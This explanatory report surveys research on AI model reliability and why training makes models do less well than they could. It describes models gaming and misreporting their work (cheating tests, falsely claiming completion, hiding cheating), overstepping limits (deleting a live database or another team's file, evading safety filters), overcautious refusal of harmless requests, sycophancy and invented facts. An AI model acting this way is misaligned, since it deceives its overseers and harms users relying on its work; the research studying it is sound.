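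Discrimination is the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. To measure it, the researchers paired every success with every failure and calculated the share of pairs in which the agent had given the success higher confidence. They also used a third measure, the Brier score, which combines the two properties. They calculated it as 1 minus the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

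Suppose a model gets 70% of its tasks right and states 70% confidence every time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help the user find the mistakes. Suppose instead it states 95% confidence on every task it gets right and 30% on every task it gets wrong. Its calibration score falls to 0.875, because 95% is too low for answers that are always right and 30% is too high for answers that are always wrong. Yet a user could find every mistake by rechecking only the low-confidence answers. The Brier score reflects this improvement by rising from 0.79 to 0.97.

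The newer models were noticeably better calibrated, especially Anthropic's. Claude Opus 4.7 was even slightly underconfident on GAIA. But on τ-bench, nearly all the models remained badly overconfident, and only the newer Claude models had improved somewhat. Calibration looked worse when the researchers included the tasks with errors, because an agent that confidently gave the right answer lost marks if the answer key was wrong.

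Discrimination improved much less. On GAIA, it did not clearly improve and was worse in some of the latest models. On τ-bench, it generally improved, but from a low level. For most models on that benchmark, setting aside the least confident answers was no better than setting aside answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. A recent model's confidence may therefore roughly match how often it succeeds without showing which answers to check.

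The researchers asked the agent afterwards how sure it was, a crude method that they tested because it is available to ordinary users. Gekhman and colleagues' work on hidden knowledge suggests that a model's internal activity can contain better information about whether an answer is right, but companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't give those users access to it.

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a discount for bereaved travellers after his journey, which the airline's policy didn't allow. He bought a full-price ticket, the airline refused the refund, and a Canadian tribunal ordered it to pay damages. Rabanser and colleagues argue that a calibration test would have revealed the problem beforehand. This is plausible, but they are judging in hindsight and didn't run their tests on that chatbot.

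### Right results that break a rule

An agent can also complete a task but do something unacceptable along the way. For example, it might change a booking correctly without checking the customer's identity. This does no harm if the caller is the account holder, but an impostor could exploit the same omission. Ordinary accuracy scores count the booking change as a success because they don't measure whether the agent checked.

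Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o check the records of each run for broken rules. They gave each violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 according to its severity. To get an agent's safety score, they multiplied the probability of a violation by the average severity when one occurs, then subtracted the result from 1. The most recent leading models broke far fewer rules than older ones, and most of the violations were minor. On τ-bench, the most common violations were charging or refunding the wrong amount.

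These findings are less certain than those on consistency, because they depend on the judgement of GPT-4o, which is older than many of the models it assessed. The researchers left safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1% would still have a high average. They give the example of a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

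A newer benchmark, ShellBench, tests agents on personal errands in an environment with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and fraudulent messages. Researchers from the OpenClaw Foundation, Hugging Face, the University of California, Berkeley and other organisations helped create it, using more than 10 million anonymised interactions between people and agents. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the agents missed at least one safety requirement in 15.7% of all attempts and in about 10% of attempts with a broadly correct result.

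Some of these failures came from overlooking a fact elsewhere in the user's files. In 79.5% of cases in one task, the agents did not allow for the need to collect a child from school. In another task, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. In 18.6% of attempts at a task involving laptop handover records, they did not spot and hide a confidential code for uploading data to a bank. A user who checked only whether the handover notes were complete would probably not notice that the code was still in them.

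### Whether more capable models will be reliable anyway

Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into a single reliability score. Over about two years of new models, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Models that reason at length before acting were generally more reliable than others, but their gain in reliability was also smaller than their gain in accuracy.

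Some of this lag comes from how the score is built. Most models were already close to the maximum for handling faults and changes of format, and those two measures make up two-ninths of the total, so that part could barely improve. Accuracy and consistency also aren't measured on a common scale, so a point of one doesn't equal a point of the other. The separate results are more informative than the total. Calibration and rule-following clearly improved, while consistency and discrimination did not improve much.

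Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is still worth measuring as models become more capable, because only perfect accuracy guarantees it. They accept that a model that always succeeds is perfectly consistent and can truthfully state 100% confidence every time. But current models are far from perfect accuracy on realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two models with the same imperfect accuracy can differ greatly in reliability. One may fail on the same tasks every time, so its developers can identify and fix the failures, while the other fails on different tasks each time. A model may also do well on a benchmark and then get much worse when the wording changes.

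Other evidence partly supports the objection. In Faghih and colleagues' results, stronger models generally had a smaller gap between the share of questions they got right on at least one wording and the share they got right on every wording. With extended reasoning, Qwen3 32B's gap shrank from 31 percentage points to 18, although the two figures come from somewhat different sets of questions. The newest of the 13 models tested are well behind today's best, which may have even smaller gaps. Greater capability does seem to make a model more reliable on tasks it has almost mastered.

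On harder tasks, even the best models remain unreliable. ShellBench ran each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News reports that the top-ranked model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. The rest may include tasks that Astra can never do as well as tasks that it does only sometimes. Telling these apart would also require the share of tasks that it solved at least once, as in the MacAgentBench results. Still, Astra is much newer than any model in the Princeton study, and a person who gave it one of these tasks every day could not assume that it would succeed today because it succeeded yesterday.

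A model's reliability also depends on the software around it. The Princeton researchers used only one agent program for each benchmark, and they acknowledge that others might have produced quite different results. On ShellBench, Astra did better than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a program called Pi, but worse in Anthropic's own Claude Code. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in Pi and 38.1% in Claude Code. Overall, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of program, but the program mattered more for the more powerful models. The ShellBench researchers did not test the software of some consumer products, so users of those products may get better or worse results than the scores suggest.

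In MacAgentBench, OpenClaw's advantage over a plain agent that worked from screenshots came mostly from prewritten instructions for common chores. Help Net Security reports that on tasks with such instructions, Claude succeeded 89.4% of the time in OpenClaw, while the plain agent succeeded 55.9% of the time. On tasks without them, most models did worse in OpenClaw than in the plain agent. A high success rate on familiar chores is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a job that nobody has prepared it for, such as most research on unsolved problems.

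A model needs to be more reliable when nobody checks its work. Rabanser and colleagues note that coding assistants became popular despite their mistakes because a programmer can review each suggestion before using it. In their view, people can get good use out of an assistant that fails one task in ten without warning, but they should not let it act alone. Human review helps only if the reviewer can recognise a bad result, which is much easier with a short piece of code than with a proposal for making AI safe.

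## Why does training produce models that do less well than they could?

Developers train a model first to predict text and then to earn high scores. Neither goal is quite the same as giving users the best answer it can, and this difference explains much of why models do less well than they could. Some of the remaining failures are random errors that training has not removed.

### Predicting likely text

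Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022), an essay from the time of OpenAI's early model GPT-3, describes a question that language models got worse at as they became more advanced. When asked what happens if you break a mirror, weaker models answered that the mirror is broken, and stronger ones answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

The stronger model may have had the better answer available. In a hypothetical follow-up in the essay, the model is asked whether breaking a mirror really brings bad luck, and it replies that this is just a superstition. This exchange had not been tested, but it fits the way text usually continues. A question about what happens when a mirror breaks is often followed by a mention of bad luck, while a question about whether the belief is true is usually followed by a rejection of it. A model trained only to predict text follows both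 patterns, and a better predictor follows them more closely.

Unlike the mirror example, OpenAI's experiment with buggy code provides evidence that the model could have done better. After seeing buggy examples, Codex wrote worse code than it was able to write, and the gap was larger in larger models.

Prediction also leads models to invent facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain this by comparing two tasks, producing statements and judging them. Suppose that a test contains equal numbers of true statements and plausible false ones, and that researchers count a model as accepting a statement if it gives that statement a high enough probability. For a model fresh from pre-training, Kalai and colleagues prove that, roughly:

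rate of producing false statements ≥ 2 × error rate on the test

The exact version subtracts two further terms, which are small if false statements greatly outnumber true ones and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

Birthdays illustrate the factor of 2. A model that has never seen a person's birthday can do no better than give all 365 dates the same probability, so it will state a wrong date 364 times out of 365. In the test, with no date more likely than another, the model rejects them all. It is right about the false half of the test and wrong about the true half, an error rate of 50%. Doubling that gives 100%, almost exactly the rate at which the model states a wrong date.

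Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear just once, a model fresh from pre-training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Their method, which goes back to Alan Turing, uses the share of items seen exactly once to estimate how much remains unseen.

A model could write "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer, as it could have with the medical references. A model that always wrote this would never give a false answer, but it would predict text very badly, so pre-training does not produce one.

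Later training removes some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues note that it makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions, and a current chatbot would probably handle the mirror question well. But the car wash question suggests that a familiar pattern can still override what a model knows on questions where developers did not think to correct the error.

### Improving what a program can score

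Reinforcement learning is easiest when a program can score the model's attempts. For code, software can test a great many attempts and mark each one pass or fail without human help. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an essay is insightful or advice is sound.

The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* quotes Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, as saying that "the more a task/job is verifiable, the more amenable it is to automation". He also observes that people who disagree about AI have often used different products. Some have tried OpenAI's free voice mode, which gets very simple questions wrong, while others pay for its best coding agent, which can spend an hour restructuring a large program without losing track of the task. According to The Decoder, models have improved more in programming and mathematics than in writing or consulting,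 as far as anyone can measure.

Karpathy's comparison does not isolate the effect of scoring, because he also says that the free products run on outdated models. A fairer test would give the same model both kinds of task. The qualifier "as far as anyone can measure" also matters, because models may have become better writers than the figures show. Writing is hard for both researchers and training software to score.

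Uneven training can leave a model without an ability or with one it doesn't use. Pre-training on many good essays may make a model able to write one, but if nothing in later training rewarded good essays over passable ones, the model has no particular tendency to write good ones. Greenblatt's impression that models barely try at writing and conceptual work would fit this explanation, though he says only that the causes are probably partly separate from those of the other failures he describes.

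A scoring method that worked for every kind of task would remove the imbalance. In the summer of 2025, rumours circulated that OpenAI had such a "universal verifier", but The Decoder reports that nothing concrete came of them.

### Rewarding work that looks successful

Where no program can score the work, people or other AI models have to, and they make mistakes. Suppose a large job has one difficult part, which the model completes 60% of the time when it tries. The judge gives 1 point for success and nothing for an honest report of failure. If the model skips the part and writes a confident report, the judge notices the omission 30% of the time and gives nothing, but gives 1 point the rest of the time. Honest work then earns an average of 0.6 points and the misleading report 0.7, so training makes misleading reports more likely. If the judge noticed half of the omissions, the misleading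 report would average only 0.5 points, and training would favor honest work.

AI judges have weaknesses that a model could learn to exploit. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they favour longer answers even when these contain errors, and they often accept false statements that read fluently. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about human judges. Training on their approval removes the errors they notice, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones they are least likely to catch.

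A judge's mistakes may also teach a model the wrong rule. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a judge who trains a model to be truthful by marking its answers right or wrong. If the judge makes one mistake, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the marks, but "say what the judge believes" still does. Even if every mark is correct, both rules fit equally well, so the marks don't favour the truth.

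In April 2026, Greenblatt published observations at Redwood Research that look much like what one would expect from this kind of training. The many cases, including the unfinished conversion that Opus 4.5 reported as a success, fall into three overlapping groups.

- **Stopping early.** Opus 4.5 often ended a large job just before it reached the limit on how much text it could take in, which was 200,000 tokens. Opus 4.6 has a limit of a million tokens, and it tended to start cutting work short somewhere around 500,000 to 700,000. When another AI pointed out that parts were missing, the models cited time constraints that did not exist or described the missing parts as future work. Greenblatt set up software that let a model stop only after it had declared the task thoroughly complete. Sometimes it made the declaration falsely.
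- **Overselling.** The models' reports often contained long lists of achievements, some with tick marks, and played down or left out what was missing. Greenblatt once had a model set up some new computers using an existing script. The script failed and printed error messages, but the model told him that the job was done. When he found that the computers did not work and asked about it, the model could tell him that the script had failed.
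- **Cheating without saying so.** Greenblatt had several agents work separately on improving a score, and one got a much better result by blatant cheating. He then asked another model to describe the different approaches and merge them. It did not flag the cheating, so he wasted time refining a mixture that included it. When he asked about cheating, the model identified it at once. On some kinds of very hard task, he has seen models cheat well over half the time.

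Greenblatt suggests that these failures have a common source in what he calls *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general learned tendency to make work look successful at the expense of actual success. He suspects that this tendency is a jumble of habits rather than a plan the models are carrying out, and that these habits earned high scores mainly because of how developers grade hard-to-check tasks. If graders rewarded a model for skipping the parts of a task where it might visibly fail and for not mentioning that it had skipped them, it would learn to do both.

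This hypothesis explains several details better than a simple lack of skill does. The parts that models skipped were usually difficult ones whose absence was not obvious. The models preferred narrow tests they could be confident of passing, and they did a poor job of testing whole programs even when Greenblatt asked for that. If they merely lacked skill, their reports should sometimes make the work sound worse than it was, but Greenblatt says he virtually never sees a model express doubt about the quality of its work.

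He also gives more innocent explanations. A model may have poor judgement about how to test software, or it may repeat a false claim because another AI's report misled it. He calls the hypothesis speculative, and he is unsure how much of the behaviour would remain if developers graded everything perfectly. Observing finished models cannot replace a direct test, which would involve training two copies of a model on the same work, one with a careless grader and one with a careful grader.

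Greenblatt also uses AI in an unusual way, often leaving agents to run unsupervised for a long time on jobs that are hard to check and near the limit of their abilities. He expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to have these problems less often. Some people have told him that OpenAI's current coding agent, also called Codex, oversells its work less than Anthropic's models but is less competent at loosely specified tasks. He saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6 than from Opus 4.5, but he had started giving the newer model harder jobs, so he cannot tell how much of the increase was due to the model. His account is good evidence that these failures happen, but it doesn't reliably show how often other users encounter them.

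### Cheating on impossible tasks

Researchers measure this behaviour under more controlled conditions by giving a model programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly and counting how often it cheats or falsely claims success. The model could instead say that it cannot solve the task, which is what a user would want.

Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' published findings that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and that GPT-5.5 lied about completing the task in 29% of samples. These figures don't show which model is more honest, because they come from different tests and measure different behaviors.

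Anthropic also ran its test with an added instruction not to cheat. The results for four of its models were:

| Model | Cheating without the instruction | Cheating with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |

Opus 4.7 cheated as often as Opus 4.5 by default, but much less often when the prompt told it not to. It could evidently refrain in most cases where it would otherwise have cheated. All the rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit a test of only 40 attempts. If so, the difference between 37.5% and 45% could easily be chance, but the fall from 45% to 12.5% is probably too large to be.

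Telling a model not to cheat does not always make it cheat less. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, gives results for impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its windows and menus. Mythos Preview cheated in 13.3% of them by default and 3.8% when told not to. Opus 4.6 cheated in 24% by default and 31.6% when told not to.

The figure for GPT-5.5 comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. GPT-5.5 did considerably worse than GPT-5.4, which had a rate of 7% on the same test. Such rates depend heavily on what the testers count as deception. An update to *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that the rate on an impossible coding task fell from 57% to 2.1% under a stricter definition.

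Newer evidence comes from different tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, which in December 2026 began publishing results from 25 scenarios where an agent could get a good score without properly doing its job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 50.9% for Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company.

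Gray Swan's rates are not comparable with the 45% and 29%, because its scenarios are not simply impossible programming tasks. But its rates vary widely among recent models, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that a developer's training methods make a large difference. Capability may also matter, since Gemini 3.8 Flash belongs to Google's faster and cheaper line of models. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*.

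Rates in ordinary use are much lower. OpenAI searched its own employees' real coding tasks for actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as making up research results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took such an action in about 1 task in 400, far more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 is more likely to go beyond what the user intended, and attributes this partly to overeagerness to complete the task.

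Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 5 and found attempts to get round safety filters or network restrictions and, more rarely, to gain illegitimate access to a service. Anthropic says that these occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the outputs it monitored and were aimed at finishing the user's task. One task can involve many outputs, so this figure can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, but Anthropic's monitoring found no instances of it in Opus 5.

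### Guessing, agreeing and refusing

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, which were all wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that models keep guessing when they are unsure because the usual tests reward it. Most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is only 10% sure of an answer scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and none by saying "I don't know", so guessing is always the better strategy. Students also guess when their tests are marked this way.

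As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold t, and taking away t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses 1 point at a threshold of 50% and 9 points at a threshold of 90%.

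Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. The first says "I don't know" to the remaining 40. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| 1 point | 60 | 40 |
| 9 points | 60 | −200 |

Under ordinary marking, the model that guesses scores higher, even though it has told its user 30 false things. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has an AI judge rate answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer with some invented facts.

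The mathematics shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how much benchmarks influence the way developers train their models. Kalai and colleagues did not test this experimentally. Developers do appear to have some choice over how often their models guess. AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of 6,000 expert-level questions, measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. The rate was about 86% for GPT-5.5 and about 36% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 therefore admitted ignorance far less often, even though it was one of the most capable models of its time.

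Training on people's preferences can teach a model to agree with its user. People tend to like answers that support what they already think, so a scoring system based on their choices may score agreement higher than correction. This is one likely reason models in Nam and colleagues' study became much less accurate when the user suggested a wrong answer. Developers have made progress with this habit, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 flatters users and invents facts markedly less than Sonnet 4.6.

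Safety training can make a model refuse harmless requests. Developers reward it for refusing to help with a cyberattack, but a request from someone testing the security of their own network can look very similar. A model trained to refuse more readily will turn away more attackers but also more legitimate users. Sonnet 5, for example, refused malicious requests in Anthropic's coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but it also refused more harmless ones. In most other areas, needless refusal seems to have become a minor problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 very rarely refuse harmless requests related to its usage policy, users' wellbeing and political bias.

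### Failures with no consistent aim

Flattery, guessing and overselling all push a model's answers in a particular direction. Other failures are more like the variation between repeated runs, where a model gets something right, then wrong, then wrong in a different way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure how much of models' error is of this second kind. They split the error into two parts:

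error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from run to run. Incoherence here is the share of the error that comes from variance. It runs from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes have no consistent direction.

For programming tasks, they compared a perfect score with the checks that a model's code passed. If the code passes a check in 70% of runs and each failure counts as an error of 1, the average error is 0.3. The squared bias is 0.3², or 0.09, and the variance is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Variance therefore accounts for 70% of the error.

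If a model's code never passes the check, all the error counts as bias, whether the model has learned to pursue the wrong aim or just doesn't know how to write the program. Hägele and colleagues associate bias with misalignment, but high bias may only mean that a task is too hard for the model. Likewise, a high share of variance may reflect improvement. When a model goes from never passing a check to passing it 70% of the time, its incoherence (the share of its error that comes from variance) rises from 0 to 0.7.

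Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The tasks included science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter runs of the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer runs, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones. Long reasoning may cause this increase, or a model may reason for longer when it is already confused.

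The effect of model size depended on how hard the question was. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors, and the errors became more consistent. On the hardest questions, they also made fewer errors, but the share due to variance (inconsistent error) stayed the same or rose, though this trend was noisy. The result was clearer when researchers trained small models of different sizes to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias (consistent error) fell much faster than variance, so they learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

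One explanation is that small random errors add up over a long series of steps unless something corrects them. Averaging several answers is one form of correction. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Averaging is much less useful when an agent takes actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting a file.

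From these results, Hägele and colleagues predict that the failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. They make an exception for tasks where training rewards something seriously different from what people want. They think the tasks they used had no such mismatch, but they worry that where one exists, it would come to account for most of the error, because greater capability would remove the variance and the other kinds of bias but not the mismatch. Hard-to-check work is the obvious example, so their results do not contradict Greenblatt's.

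### What greater capability is likely to fix

Better reasoning has already removed some failures. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. Models process text as tokens, which often contain several letters, so their input doesn't directly show the spelling. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Mistakes that come from following a familiar pattern, such as the car wash answer, should also become rarer as models get better at checking their first response. Random errors should decline on tasks that are easy for models, but may still make up a large share of failures on the hardest ones.

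A model that knows more has to guess on fewer questions, but this doesn't change the reward for guessing on the rest. Kalai and colleagues point out that search tools don't change it either, because a model that searches and finds nothing still gains by guessing if the test gives no credit for admitting it doesn't know.

More capable models could produce either fewer misleading reports or more. In the earlier example of a job with one difficult part, a more capable model might succeed at that part 90% of the time instead of 60%. Honest work would then earn more than the misleading report, which earns 0.7 points. But the same model might also write more convincing reports. If the judge noticed only 5% of its omissions, the misleading report would earn 0.95 points and training would favour it again. Greenblatt's impression is that models have been improving faster at seeming useful than at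 being useful, especially in areas that are hard to check.

His forecasts of April 2026 are therefore fairly optimistic. He gave a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year and a 45% chance that it would be virtually gone, on tasks as hard for the newer models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He was more confident that models would stop abandoning work for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

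The evidence up to December 2026 is mixed. GPT-5.6 overstepped its users' wishes more than GPT-5.5 had. In September, *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* (Moon, 2026) reported further cases that OpenAI had disclosed, including models that fabricated information. The low rates for the best models in Gray Swan's test are more encouraging. None of this settles Greenblatt's forecasts, which run until April 2027. He argues that a fixed set of tasks is a poor way to judge progress because models misbehave most on work near the limit of their abilities, and that limit keeps moving, so a model that has stopped cheating on last year's hard tasks may still cheat on newer ones.

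Greenblatt thinks it very likely that similar behaviour will persist on tasks where experts often disagree, automatic tests don't help, and checking an answer is not much easier than producing one. Companies have a commercial reason to fix the failures their customers notice, but he doubts this will be enough. If they fix these failures by collecting better scores for work that is fairly easy to check, the improvement may not carry over to other work, including much of the research on AI safety. If they find training methods whose benefits spread to every kind of task, he expects these to solve most or all of the problem, provided the models are not secretly working against their developers.

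## How much of the gap comes from the way people ask?

Benchmark questions are easier to understand than most requests from real users. A benchmark question normally contains every fact the answer depends on in a single message, and a program or an answer key then checks the reply. Someone who asks a chatbot for help may leave out an important fact, mention several unimportant ones, and work out what they want only after seeing a first reply. They also have to recognise a good answer and act on it. Rewording a question can change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same, and real requests differ from test questions in much more than wording.

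### A trial with medical scenarios

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compared what models could do alone with what people could do with them. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and bleeding around the brain. They revised each one until they agreed which of five courses of action, ranging from self-care to calling an ambulance, was right. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider. Each scenario also included details irrelevant to the illness, so readers had to pick out what mattered.

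The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults living in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used one model: GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the web before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, and most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Participants did up to two scenarios each, which gave 600 responses per group. For each scenario, they chose a course of action and named the medical conditions they thought relevant.

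| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant using the model names a relevant condition | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant using the model chooses the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

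The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users, which implies that the control group succeeded at most about 48% of the time. They chose the right course of action about as often as the chatbot users did. Across all four groups, 43% of these choices were right, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing.

### Where the information was lost

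The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 95% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only about 69% of their conversations with participants. To find out why, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked. Several people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress might be the cause, which gave the model little opportunity to suggest other causes. One withheld information to test the model's suggestions.

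The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In another conversation, the model focused too much on a passing mention of Saudi Arabia.

More was lost between the model's replies and the participants' final answers. The right condition came up in about 69% of conversations but in fewer than 35% of final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose barely better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Some of this second loss comes from the scoring, which favoured longer lists because it counted an answer as right if any condition in it was right. But the instructions asked for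 all the relevant conditions, and a participant who left out the right one had not understood its importance.

The usual tests did not reveal these problems. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of the people using them succeeded. The researchers also ran the trial with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants, and they did well in different scenarios.

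Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. The researchers say it is unclear whether newer ones would help real users more or only do better on their own. More medical knowledge would have done little to help users name conditions, because the models alone already named them almost perfectly. A newer model might still ask better questions or explain its advice more clearly. The participants were also reading about an illness they did not have. Real patients could notice more when questioned, but they might also be frightened or in pain.

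Other research on deciding where to seek care has had similar results. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies, in which language models chose correctly in 57.8% to 76.0% of cases and members of the public in 47.3% to 62.4%. But in a randomised trial reported in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people's accuracy did not improve with ChatGPT's help. It was 54.8% before they used ChatGPT and 54.2% afterwards. With Ada, an app that takes users through a series of questions about their symptoms, accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5%. The questions may be one reason for Ada's advantage, though the two systems differ in many other ways.

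### Requests spread over several messages

People often explain what they want over several messages. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models cope with this by splitting complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. In one school mathematics problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to get 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight. The remaining facts follow one at a time, with the melting last in the list.

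If a model answers after it learns that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, but before it learns that some melt, it will say three hours. Since 8 melt every hour, Jay gains only 12 an hour and needs five hours, so the model has to give up its first answer to get the problem right.

Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It revealed at most one piece per message and chose whichever piece best fitted the conversation, so the tested model could get a particular fact by asking for it. The researchers tested 15 models on 600 instructions, which covered programming, database queries, software tool use, mathematics, table captions and document summaries. They ran each instruction ten times and counted the best answer the model gave at any point in the conversation. This gave models some advantage over the ordinary test, which allowed only one try.

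Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in pieces over several messages, and scores fell by an average of 39%. When all the pieces came in one message as a list, the models kept about 95% of their original score. The pieces therefore contained nearly all the necessary information, and most of the drop came from spreading them out.

Laban and colleagues divided the drop into two parts. They defined a model's aptitude on an instruction as its 90th percentile score over the ten runs, which shows how well it does when things go well. Its unreliability is the gap between good runs and bad ones:

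U = (90th percentile score) − (10th percentile score)

Average aptitude fell by 16%, while unreliability rose by 112%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's good runs, for example, fell from 83 points to 71, but its bad runs fell from 70 to 20. The models could usually still do the tasks, but much less dependably. The more capable models were also more reliable when given complete instructions, but all of them were very unreliable when the instructions were split, with an average gap of about 50 points between good and bad runs.

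Laban and colleagues trace the problem mainly to models answering too early. A model fills in the missing details with assumptions, writes a full solution, and then relies too much on that solution when the user adds new facts. It also gives too much weight to the first and last messages and too little to those in between. The two reasoning models in the study, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. Their replies were about a third longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Setting the temperature to zero did not solve the problem either.

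On a set of 31 relatively complex instructions, splitting each one across just two messages lowered GPT-4o's score in its bad runs from 81 points to 38. But two models showed no clear loss when translating a document that arrived a few sentences at a time. Each new part of a translation can follow the last one, whereas a new fact about melting snowballs changes the whole answer.

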